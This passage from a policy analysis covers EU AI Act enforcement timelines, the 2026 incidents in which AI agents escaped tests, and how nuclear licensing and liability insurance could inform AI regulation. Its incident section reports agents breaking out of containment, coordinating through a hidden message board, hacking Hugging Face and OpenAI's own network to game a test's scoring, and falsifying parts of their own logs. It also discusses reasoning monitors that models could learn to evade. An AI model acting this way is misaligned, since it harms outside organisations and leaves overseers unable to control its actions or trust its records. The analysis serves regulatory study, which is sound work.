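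### Do companies change before the fine?

This record may show that enforcement is too slow for a technology that changes within months. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the X fine but complained that it "comes very late" (*EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X*, 2025). X kept its checkmark throughout the investigation. In March 2025, almost a year after the search case opened, Google's parent Alphabet told the Commission that it had made no further changes (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). In the Meta case, officials found that the risk of scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged through four annual risk reports.

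Good evidence also supports the other reading, that the fine matters less than the proceedings because companies adapt while a case is running. Meta offered European users a version with less personalised advertising in November 2024, five months before its fine. Google had started testing new search layouts and changed its terms for app developers by the time the Commission fined it.

Some companies avoid a fine by making binding commitments, which EU Law Analysis (2025) compares to a settlement. TikTok made commitments about its advertising archive on the same day the Commission fined X, partly for the same kind of failing. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* lists the changes TikTok agreed to, which include showing each advertisement in full and updating the archive faster.

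The timing of these changes weakens the optimistic reading. Alphabet made no changes until after the preliminary findings, and TikTok settled more than 21 months after its case opened, almost as long as X's case took to reach a fine. In the seven cases in the table, the median time from opening to preliminary findings was 270 days. Companies seem to change mostly after the Commission has set out its evidence, not when it starts investigating.

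Binding commitments can also be inadequate. AliExpress made them in June 2025 on several parts of its case, but the Commission still fined it a year later over its wider risk management. Jahangir reports that officials found the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside checks, both of which an AI company's commitments would need.

If the first AI Act case opens in early January 2027 and takes the median time, the company will receive preliminary findings around October 2027 and a fine in late December 2028. If it replaces its model every four or five months, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, the findings would arrive about two models after the one that prompted the case, and the fine about five models after it.

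A late decision can still help, because a company often carries its practices from one model to the next. If it tests carelessly or guards its weights badly, a case about an old model can make later ones safer. The Commission could also reach a decision sooner by taking a narrow case first, as it did with X, and leaving the harder questions for later. But a late decision helps only if the old model has done no irreversible harm in the meantime. To prevent such harm, the Commission would do better to follow its handling of TikTok Lite, which it took a week to stop, than its handling of X, which it took two years to fine. It has not yet shown that it can act as fast against a product its maker badly wants to keep.

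## The AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026, and the EU's response

Three weeks before the Commission gained its powers over AI models, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Anthropic and Google later found that their models had also entered outside systems during tests. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and may soon open formal cases, but it will have to show that the AI Act covers what happens in a test.

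### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The trouble began two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work separately and, in many cases, without internet access. But they drew software from a shared service, and they discovered how to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. When the service broke down in early July, however, the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their repairs wiped the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing.

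The tests measured how well several models could attack software. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models were capable of. On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks set up a new message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

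About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The attack began in earnest on 11 July. The agents ran their own code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Agents then attacked OpenAI's research network and gained full control of one group of machines before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had reported an intrusion.

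The agents were trying to pass their test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. Many agents had already worked out the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. Another had doubts but carried on after a fellow agent gave the go-ahead.

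These findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They did not study the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the large volume of material. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own records, though only on a small scale. An authority investigating such an incident therefore cannot fully trust the logs, even if the company hands over all of them.

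### The other companies look

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test runs (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). On 30 July it announced three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

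A company that never searches its test records may truthfully say it knows of no serious incidents. Anthropic searched its records because a competitor had disclosed an incident, and it might not otherwise have found its three cases. Requiring companies to search their records would make the duty to report much more useful.

Companies also don't always report what they know. Soares notes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an incident in May. OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, an outside service that distributes software. The Commission says the Act required a report, which implies that it thinks at least some of the Act's duties apply during testing.

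### Two rounds of questions

Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could not yet compel them to answer. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained about Europe's "silence" over the first incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

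| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The first formal requests for information go to several providers |
| 9 October | Virkkunen describes those requests to the scientific panel |
| 14 October | Virkkunen mentions requests in Dublin, and Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received some about the incidents |
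| 24 November | Uuk's newsletter covers a request to both companies for additional information |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

The August requests, which some accounts conflate with the October ones, went to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission did not name them. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore not have been among the recipients. The questions covered security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). A provider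 could answer all the questions without having had an incident.

In Dublin, Virkkunen listed the same three topics and named no company. The news about OpenAI and Anthropic came from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office wrote to them after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc also dates these requests to October. The most likely sequence is a general round in August, questions about the incidents in October and perhaps a follow-up in November.

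If so, the first binding questions about the Hugging Face attack came more than two months after OpenAI disclosed it. The delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI had stopped the tests and locked away the internal model's weights. But the Commission was relying on the company to do both. In the TikTok Lite case, the Commission had demanded a missing risk assessment within 24 hours, and it could have set OpenAI a similarly short deadline from 2 August. On 6 December it was still assessing the two companies' replies.

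Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology feared that spectacular incidents would draw attention away from risks to fundamental rights. Enforcement "should not be headline-driven", she told Bertuzzi in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*. Her warning also applies to catastrophic risks. The summer's incidents have drawn attention to agents that escape, but there may be no minor incident to warn officials before someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the AI Office, which could make it easier to balance these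 priorities if the 2027 budget includes them.

### Does the Act cover a test?

EU officials say the Act is strong enough, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). That is true only if the Act applies, but three of its provisions protect research.

| Provision | What it exempts | Does it cover OpenAI's internal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Models developed and put into service only for scientific research | Probably not, if the research also served OpenAI's products |
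| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a model is on the market, except testing in real-world conditions | On a plain reading, yes |
| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market, which fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model | On a plain reading, yes |

Wernick and Meding (2025) explain in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that research aimed at a product does not meet the "sole purpose" condition in Article 2(6). A company's internal work is therefore protected mainly by Article 2(8), which lets developers experiment freely as long as the product complies when they sell it. Article 3(63) adds to this protection because the safety duties in Article 55 apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a model outside its definition of a general-purpose model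 is exempt from them.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during a test, and he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

The Commission has given two different answers about the testing phase. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. But an official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this view, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU (Bot Mutiny).

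The official's version makes political sense but has little support in the Act's text. An escape is not a commercial supply, so it does not place a model on the market. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions an impact on the EU market, but the phrase describes which risks count as systemic, not when the law starts to apply. The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't support the official's version much either, because it concerns deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant its test to stay closed.

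Recital 97 gives the Commission a somewhat better argument. It says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model purely internally, as long as that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A break-in at a platform that holds other people's data arguably does affect their rights. But a recital can only help interpret an article and cannot override it.

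### A case about the provider

The Commission would do better to focus on the company than on the escaped model. OpenAI sells systemic-risk models in the EU, so Article 55 already binds it as a provider. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that reading some support because it refers to risks from development.

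At least one of the models also seems to fall outside the research exemption in Article 2(8), which covers testing only before a model goes on the market. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that one of the two models involved was not yet public, which implies that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the model was already available in the EU, the exemption did not cover its tests in July.

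The duty to protect systemic-risk models against intrusion may also matter, since the agents took control of some of OpenAI's research machines. OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or its products, but the Commission could ask whether an intruder could have reached the weights of a model on sale by the same route. If so, the Commission could pursue that as a breach without settling what the exemption means.

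A case built this way has two weaknesses. The internal model did most of the damage, so a decision limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would cover only a small part of what happened. And the attack took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so the Commission would probably need to find failures that continued after 2 August. OpenAI announced extensive changes on 26 August, so the Commission may be able to fine it for only a few weeks of failures. For both reasons, a fine would probably be modest, well below the 3 per cent cap.

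The Commission would also have to prove at least negligence. OpenAI can say that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, but it has admitted that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's admissions would be useful evidence, but if the Commission punished the company mainly on the basis of its own published account, other companies would publish less. The Commission could instead lower fines for companies that are open about incidents and be stricter about incidents that companies don't report, such as the one in May.

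### Harm before release

Even if the EU courts accepted the Commission's widest reading, a withdrawal order would not have helped, because OpenAI never meant to release the internal model. For the same reason, OpenAI would never have applied for a licence to sell it, so requiring one would not have helped either.

A licensing system could even increase the danger. An authority that had to approve a model before sale would want evidence of what the model could do, and the company would have to run tests like these to provide it. The earlier example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights assumed that testing was safe. Publishing at once was worth 5 on average, and testing for one period first was worth 9. Suppose instead that a dangerous model has a one in four chance of escaping during the tests and doing its full damage of 150. Since one model in ten is dangerous, the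 tests carry an expected loss of 3.75, so testing first is worth only 5.25, barely more than publishing at once. If better containment cuts the chance of escape to one in a hundred, testing first is worth 8.85.

The Hugging Face attack did no serious irreversible harm, since the company could replace its credentials and repair its servers. But a model that copied itself to outside computers during a test, or damaged a power grid, could do lasting harm before anyone outside the developer knew the model existed. To prevent such harm, a rule has to apply before the test starts. It could set conditions for dangerous tests or, more drastically, require approval before training.

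### California goes to court

The American response has also come after the event. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's speech. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the agents' attack broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit (Bot Mutiny).

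California brought its own suit on 16 November, four months after the attack. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

Unlike the AI Act, a claim about a company's conduct need not depend on whether the model was on sale. It can also penalise carelessness that no specific rule forbids. However, the state has to prove its case, and OpenAI can argue that nobody had seen agents organise themselves in this way. That argument will be much weaker for any developer whose agents later escape in a similar way, because OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and published a list of what went wrong.

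The damage at Hugging Face was limited, so ordinary compensation from the suit would be small compared with the value of finishing a model early. This is a common weakness of liability as a deterrent to catastrophe. Punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes could increase the amount the defendant would have to pay.

Victims in Europe have less to rely on. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates people, not companies such as Hugging Face. A manufacturer can also argue that it did not want the product to leave its control. In his interview with Soares, Gori asked whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. The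 second approach is clearly better, because even a careless developer does not want its agents to escape.

### What rules for testing would need

The Act's drafters considered the loss of human control. But its most detailed checks come before a model's release, and the summer's incidents showed that a model can be more dangerous in the laboratory than in its commercial version. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to attack computer systems in some cases fell more than a hundredfold. An authority that examined only the commercial version would have seen a much safer model than the one OpenAI was running internally.

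OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags bad behaviour, but it did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring for tests of its most capable models, and expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. A regulator could make both practices mandatory, although such monitoring will help less if models learn to hide their reasoning.

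Evaluators also have to study groups of agents, because a test of a single agent wouldn't show how agents act together. The agents on the message board divided up the work and did things that none could have done alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. The AI Office could ask providers what happens when thousands of copies run at once and find a way to communicate.

After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 already gives evaluators deep access to a model and the systems that host it. But Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interviews with staff, and in this case the staff knew which warnings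 had reached whom, which investigators might not have learned from the logs alone.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved on to another. A general rule for dangerous tests would avoid this problem because it would also apply to the next model.

Such a rule could easily go too far. Companies run these tests to find out which safeguards a model needs, and if testing became slow or legally risky, some would test less and release models they understood poorly. The duties should therefore depend on the danger of the test, with special containment required when thousands of capable agents attack software but not when a model's spelling is tested. The Commission could encourage such duties through the Code of Practice, which is easier to revise than the Act. But the Code is voluntary, and a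 company that refused to follow it could still argue that Article 2(8) exempts its tests. Legislators would have to narrow that exemption to bind every developer.

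## Licensing of nuclear power plants

A nuclear reactor becomes dangerous at a predictable moment, when its operator loads the fuel and starts the chain reaction. The law can therefore require permission beforehand. In the EU, the Euratom nuclear safety directive of 2009 requires every member state to ban the operation of nuclear installations without a licence. The applicant must demonstrate that the installation is safe, and an independent national authority can later suspend the licence. The US system is similar, and its public records make it easy to follow a single reactor through the licensing process.

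### From design to fuel

Vogtle 3 in Georgia was the first US reactor to start up under a combined licence for construction and operation, an option that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced in 1989.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2002 | Westinghouse asks the NRC to certify its AP1000 reactor design |
| January 2006 | The NRC certifies the design |
| May 2007 | Westinghouse applies to change the design |
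| March 2008 | Southern Nuclear applies for a licence to build and run two AP1000s at Vogtle |
| December 2011 | The NRC certifies the changed design |
| February 2012 | The NRC's commissioners approve the licence by four votes to one |
| 29 July 2022 | Southern Nuclear reports that Vogtle 3 has met all its acceptance criteria |
| 3 August 2022 | The NRC allows fuel loading and operation |

Builders can use a certified design at several sites without defending it again each time. But Westinghouse altered the AP1000 to suit its customers, and the American Nuclear Society notes that reviewing the changes took about as long as reviewing a new design. In May 2011 the NRC still had questions about the shield building and the pressure an accident could cause inside the plant. Westinghouse had to resolve them before the NRC would consider final approval, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000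 concerns for NRC* (2011). The NRC could withhold approval without proving the design unsafe, whereas under the AI Act a model can stay on sale while officials look for evidence against it.

An independent committee of experts also reviewed the Vogtle application, and the NRC held public hearings. The decision took just under 48 months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against because he wanted a binding commitment to make the safety changes prompted by the Fukushima accident.

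The licence allowed Southern Nuclear to build the reactor but not yet to load fuel. First the company had to complete 398 sets of inspections, tests and analyses, each with its own acceptance criteria (POWER Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*). The law requires the NRC to find that a plant has met all these criteria before it operates (Federal Register, 2022). The NRC (2022) said it had independently verified that Vogtle 3 was built properly. Operators then tested the reactor for several months while raising its power in steps. Inspectors based at the plant continue to monitor it. The licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20.

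Earlier US reactors needed two separate approvals, a construction permit and later an operating licence. Developers can still choose that route, and some do.

### Layers of protection and a fault tree

The licensing authority has to judge the risk of a core meltdown at a plant where none has happened, and it can't test the reactor by causing one. Engineers begin with defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. Careful design prevents most faults, control systems correct small ones, and emergency cooling deals with larger ones. If the core melts anyway, a strong containment building should hold the radioactive material, and evacuation plans protect people if it doesn't.

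Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often all the layers that prevent an accident would fail together. One of its main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen to cause the accident, and add the probabilities of rare failures when any one of them is enough.

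Suppose a reactor's core melts if the plant loses grid power, both emergency generators fail, and a pump driven by the reactor's own steam fails.

| Event | Probability or frequency |
|---|---|
| The grid fails | once in 20 years, or 0.05 a year |
| Both generators fail (1 in 50 each) | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| The steam-driven pump fails | 1 in 20, or 0.05 |
| All of these happen together | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 = 0.000001 a year |

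Multiplying the failure probabilities gives one meltdown in a million years, but this assumes that the failures are independent. If the calculation leaves out a flood that comes once in 1,000 years and would knock out the grid connection, both generators and the pump, the actual rate is about one meltdown in 1,000 years, a thousand times higher than calculated.

### Safety goals and the accident record

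The NRC uses two numerical benchmarks. Core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large release of radioactive material before people can evacuate should happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. These benchmarks derive from a 1986 policy that living near a plant should increase a person's risk of dying in an accident or from cancer by no more than 0.1 per cent.

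The Euratom directive, which the EU tightened in 2014, requires new reactors to be designed to avoid radioactive releases that would leave too little time for emergency measures or require protective measures with no limit in area or duration. This goal singles out the harms that are hardest to undo, which the AI Act does not do.

The table compares the US benchmarks with the record of commercial reactors. It counts the five reactors that melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and leaves out a few smaller accidents at early plants. It also counts every large release, whether early or late.

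| | US benchmark | World, about 20,000 reactor-years | US, about 5,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 5 reactors, or 1 in 4,000 | 1 reactor, or 1 in 5,000 |
| Large release | 1 in 100,000 | 4 reactors, or 1 in 5,000 | none |

The world record is clearly worse than the benchmarks, although Chernobyl's designers never had to meet them. The US record is better, but it is too short to show that reactors meet the second benchmark. If there has been no large release in n reactor-years, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, which for the US is 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 reactor-years without a large release, or about 3,200 years with today's 94 US reactors. Even after 70 years of nuclear power, estimates of how often the rarest accidents happen therefore depend on calculation.

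Early estimates of how often reactor cores would be damaged differed widely. A 1981 study of insurance premiums found that insurers expected core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (cited in Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The US government's main risk study, published in 1975, had estimated once in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers more accurate. The longer US record now looks closer to the government's figure, but partly because operators improved their plants after the first meltdown.

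A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, about a year after it received its operating licence. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A misleading light suggested that the valve had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted, but the containment held nearly all the radioactive material. The licensing review had concentrated on equipment and large pipe breaks, and paid too little attention to small faults and the people in the control room. The same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2026, when the people who repaired its software service in July did not know what another team had noticed in May.

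A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986 during a safety test, after operators switched off some of its protections. The reactor's power tended to rise when its cooling water boiled, and inserting the control rods could briefly raise it further. It also lacked a full containment building. Some Soviet specialists knew about these flaws, but the safety authority was too weak to insist on repairs, and a licence from such an authority offers little protection. The accident also shows why an authority should set conditions for dangerous tests as well as for normal use. The fallout reached people across Europe who had no say in Soviet licensing.

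In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant. TEPCO, the plant's owner, had prepared it for waves of less than 6 metres. The water disabled most of the emergency power, and three cores melted. TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but the company had not built defences against one that high, and the regulator had not forced it to. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between TEPCO and the regulator. The licensing decision was decades old and no longer reflected the science. EU law now requires a full safety review at least every ten years, but that interval would be far too long for AI models.

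### What licensing costs

Vogtle 3's licence review took four years, and construction then took more than ten. The direct fees were a smaller burden. The NRC charges applicants for its staff's time and recovers most of its other costs through annual fees (Federal Register, 2026). The hourly rate is $337, or $154 for some work on advanced reactors (American Nuclear Society, *NRC news*). At the full rate, a 100,000-hour review would cost about $34 million. The annual fee for each operating reactor is about $5.6 million (PolicyRisk, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*).

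A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 5 per cent pays $500 million in interest for each year of delay, about 90 times the annual fee. The estimate for the two new Vogtle reactors was $14 billion when the project was licensed, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, and the final cost was more than $30 billion.

People disagree about how much regulation is to blame for this. During the earlier wave of construction, separate permits for building and operating often led to changes during the work, according to ENR's *Measuring the Significance of A New Nuclear Powerplant License*. Critics say that increasingly strict safety rules made American reactors unaffordable. Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that construction costs had risen sharply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, so licensing alone can't explain the increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues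 (2020) attributed over half of the US cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers, and found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. At Vogtle, construction began before the detailed design was finished, and Westinghouse went bankrupt during the project. Regulation probably added substantially to the cost of nuclear power, but poor management and a lack of repeated, standard projects seem to have mattered at least as much.

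Excessive caution can also cause deaths. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. A reactor the size of Vogtle 3 generates nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, so if coal plants with that death rate supplied the electricity instead, each year of delay would cause about 200 deaths. Those deaths are as irreversible as deaths from a nuclear accident, but nobody can identify the victims, and an authority is much less likely to be blamed.

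### Faster decisions since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months. The new rules had to include an 18-month deadline for decisions on building and operating new reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A year later the NRC was working on 33 sets of rules at once, compared with its usual three to six a year (American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026)). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said some final rules might miss the 23 November 2026 deadline.

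One early test was TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, which in March 2026 became the first commercial reactor in nearly a decade to receive a construction permit. The NRC staff finished the technical review in less than 18 months, nine months faster than they had first estimated, according to POWER Magazine. The order does not fully explain this speed, since the review began a year before it. The company had also done five years of engineering and a million staff hours of preparation, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). TerraPower still needs an operating licence before it can run the plant.

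The NRC finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order in October 2026. Applicants can now use test data from demonstration reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have authorised. They must still show that the commercial plant complies and explain how it differs from the demonstration reactor (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Another rule is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year, partly by starting them before the staff complete their review. It does not change the safety standards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Both changes seem sensible because they save time without reducing what applicants must prove.

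A third rule carries more risk. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes how the independent expert committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. That saves the experts' time, but someone has to recognise which issues are significant, and the stuck valve at Three Mile Island had looked minor. Political pressure is also a concern. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, and Chernobyl and Fukushima both showed that an authority's lack of independence can contribute to accidents. It is too early to tell whether the faster reviews are less safe, because accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove very little.

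### Who pays after an accident

Even with all these checks, lawmakers assumed that a licensed reactor might still have an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore set up a system of liability, which has four main features:

- **Strict liability.** Victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless. In the US, this applies once the NRC has formally declared a serious accident, which it never did for Three Mile Island.
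- **Exclusive liability.** Many countries direct all claims to the operator, so that victims need not work out which supplier was at fault. US law gets a similar result by making the operator's cover pay for whoever is liable.
- **A cap.** The industry pays up to a fixed total for each accident.
- **Compulsory insurance.** An operator must prove that it can pay its share as a condition of its licence.

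Each US nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident at any site costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to $158 million per reactor. Together these two layers provide up to $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 per cent surcharge (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If the damage exceeds that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

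The second layer gives every operator a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. But the total is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 23.4 trillion yen (about $160 billion), roughly ten times what the US scheme would pay. The cap made private investment possible by leaving the rest of the risk with victims and taxpayers.

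### Trout's plan for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024), who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes adapting this system to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance against these events. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay by itself, but doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

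The insurance is meant to reduce risk as well as compensate victims. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and a large premium would make it face the cost before an accident. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect plants, and they charge more for sites that perform badly. Reactor owners also founded their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout reports that this body once got a utility's top executives dismissed by sharing its ignored warnings with the board and the NRC.

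Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout argues in a 2025 paper that insurance reduces harm overall only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer works hard enough to correct this. The insurer is most likely to do so if it specialises in a few large customers, covers a catastrophic risk and faces clear rules on liability. The best insurer is usually a mutual, which its customers own, because every member benefits when the others have fewer accidents. If liability is unclear, an insurer may find it cheaper to help a customer hide evidence than to prevent harm.

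For AI, Trout recommends requiring only the few leading developers to insure, and only against named catastrophic risks, with policies of at least about $2 billion. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers did not. Insurers told Trout that smaller policies might have annual premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford.

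### Losses that no insurer could cover

However, an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. In the earlier example, a safeguard that halved the one-in-a-thousand chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe was worth €500 million to society. It would save an insurer with a €2 billion policy only €1 million in expected claims. With a €20 billion policy, close to the $20 billion that Trout considers the commercial maximum, it would save €10 million. An insurer that cared only about expected claims would have little reason to look for such a safeguard. Insurers may do more because a single huge claim could bankrupt them, and their inspectors may spot problems that developers have overlooked. But a policy of this size would probably do much more to prevent a $5 billion accident than a society-wide one.

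Insurers also need a limit on how much they could lose, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists among the usual tests of an insurable risk. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the US alone. A man-made epidemic on that scale would cost 500 times the commercial insurance maximum. They suggest a mutual insurer, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and a government guarantee for losses beyond what those two can cover. The government could also share results from its secret tests of dangerous capabilities to help the insurer set its prices.

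*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state support, such as a guarantee, could leave companies with the profits and the public with the losses. To avoid this, Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the uninsurable risk it creates. Independent experts and the developers would estimate the risk, and the government would pay them more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. A developer's answer might not count towards its own fee.

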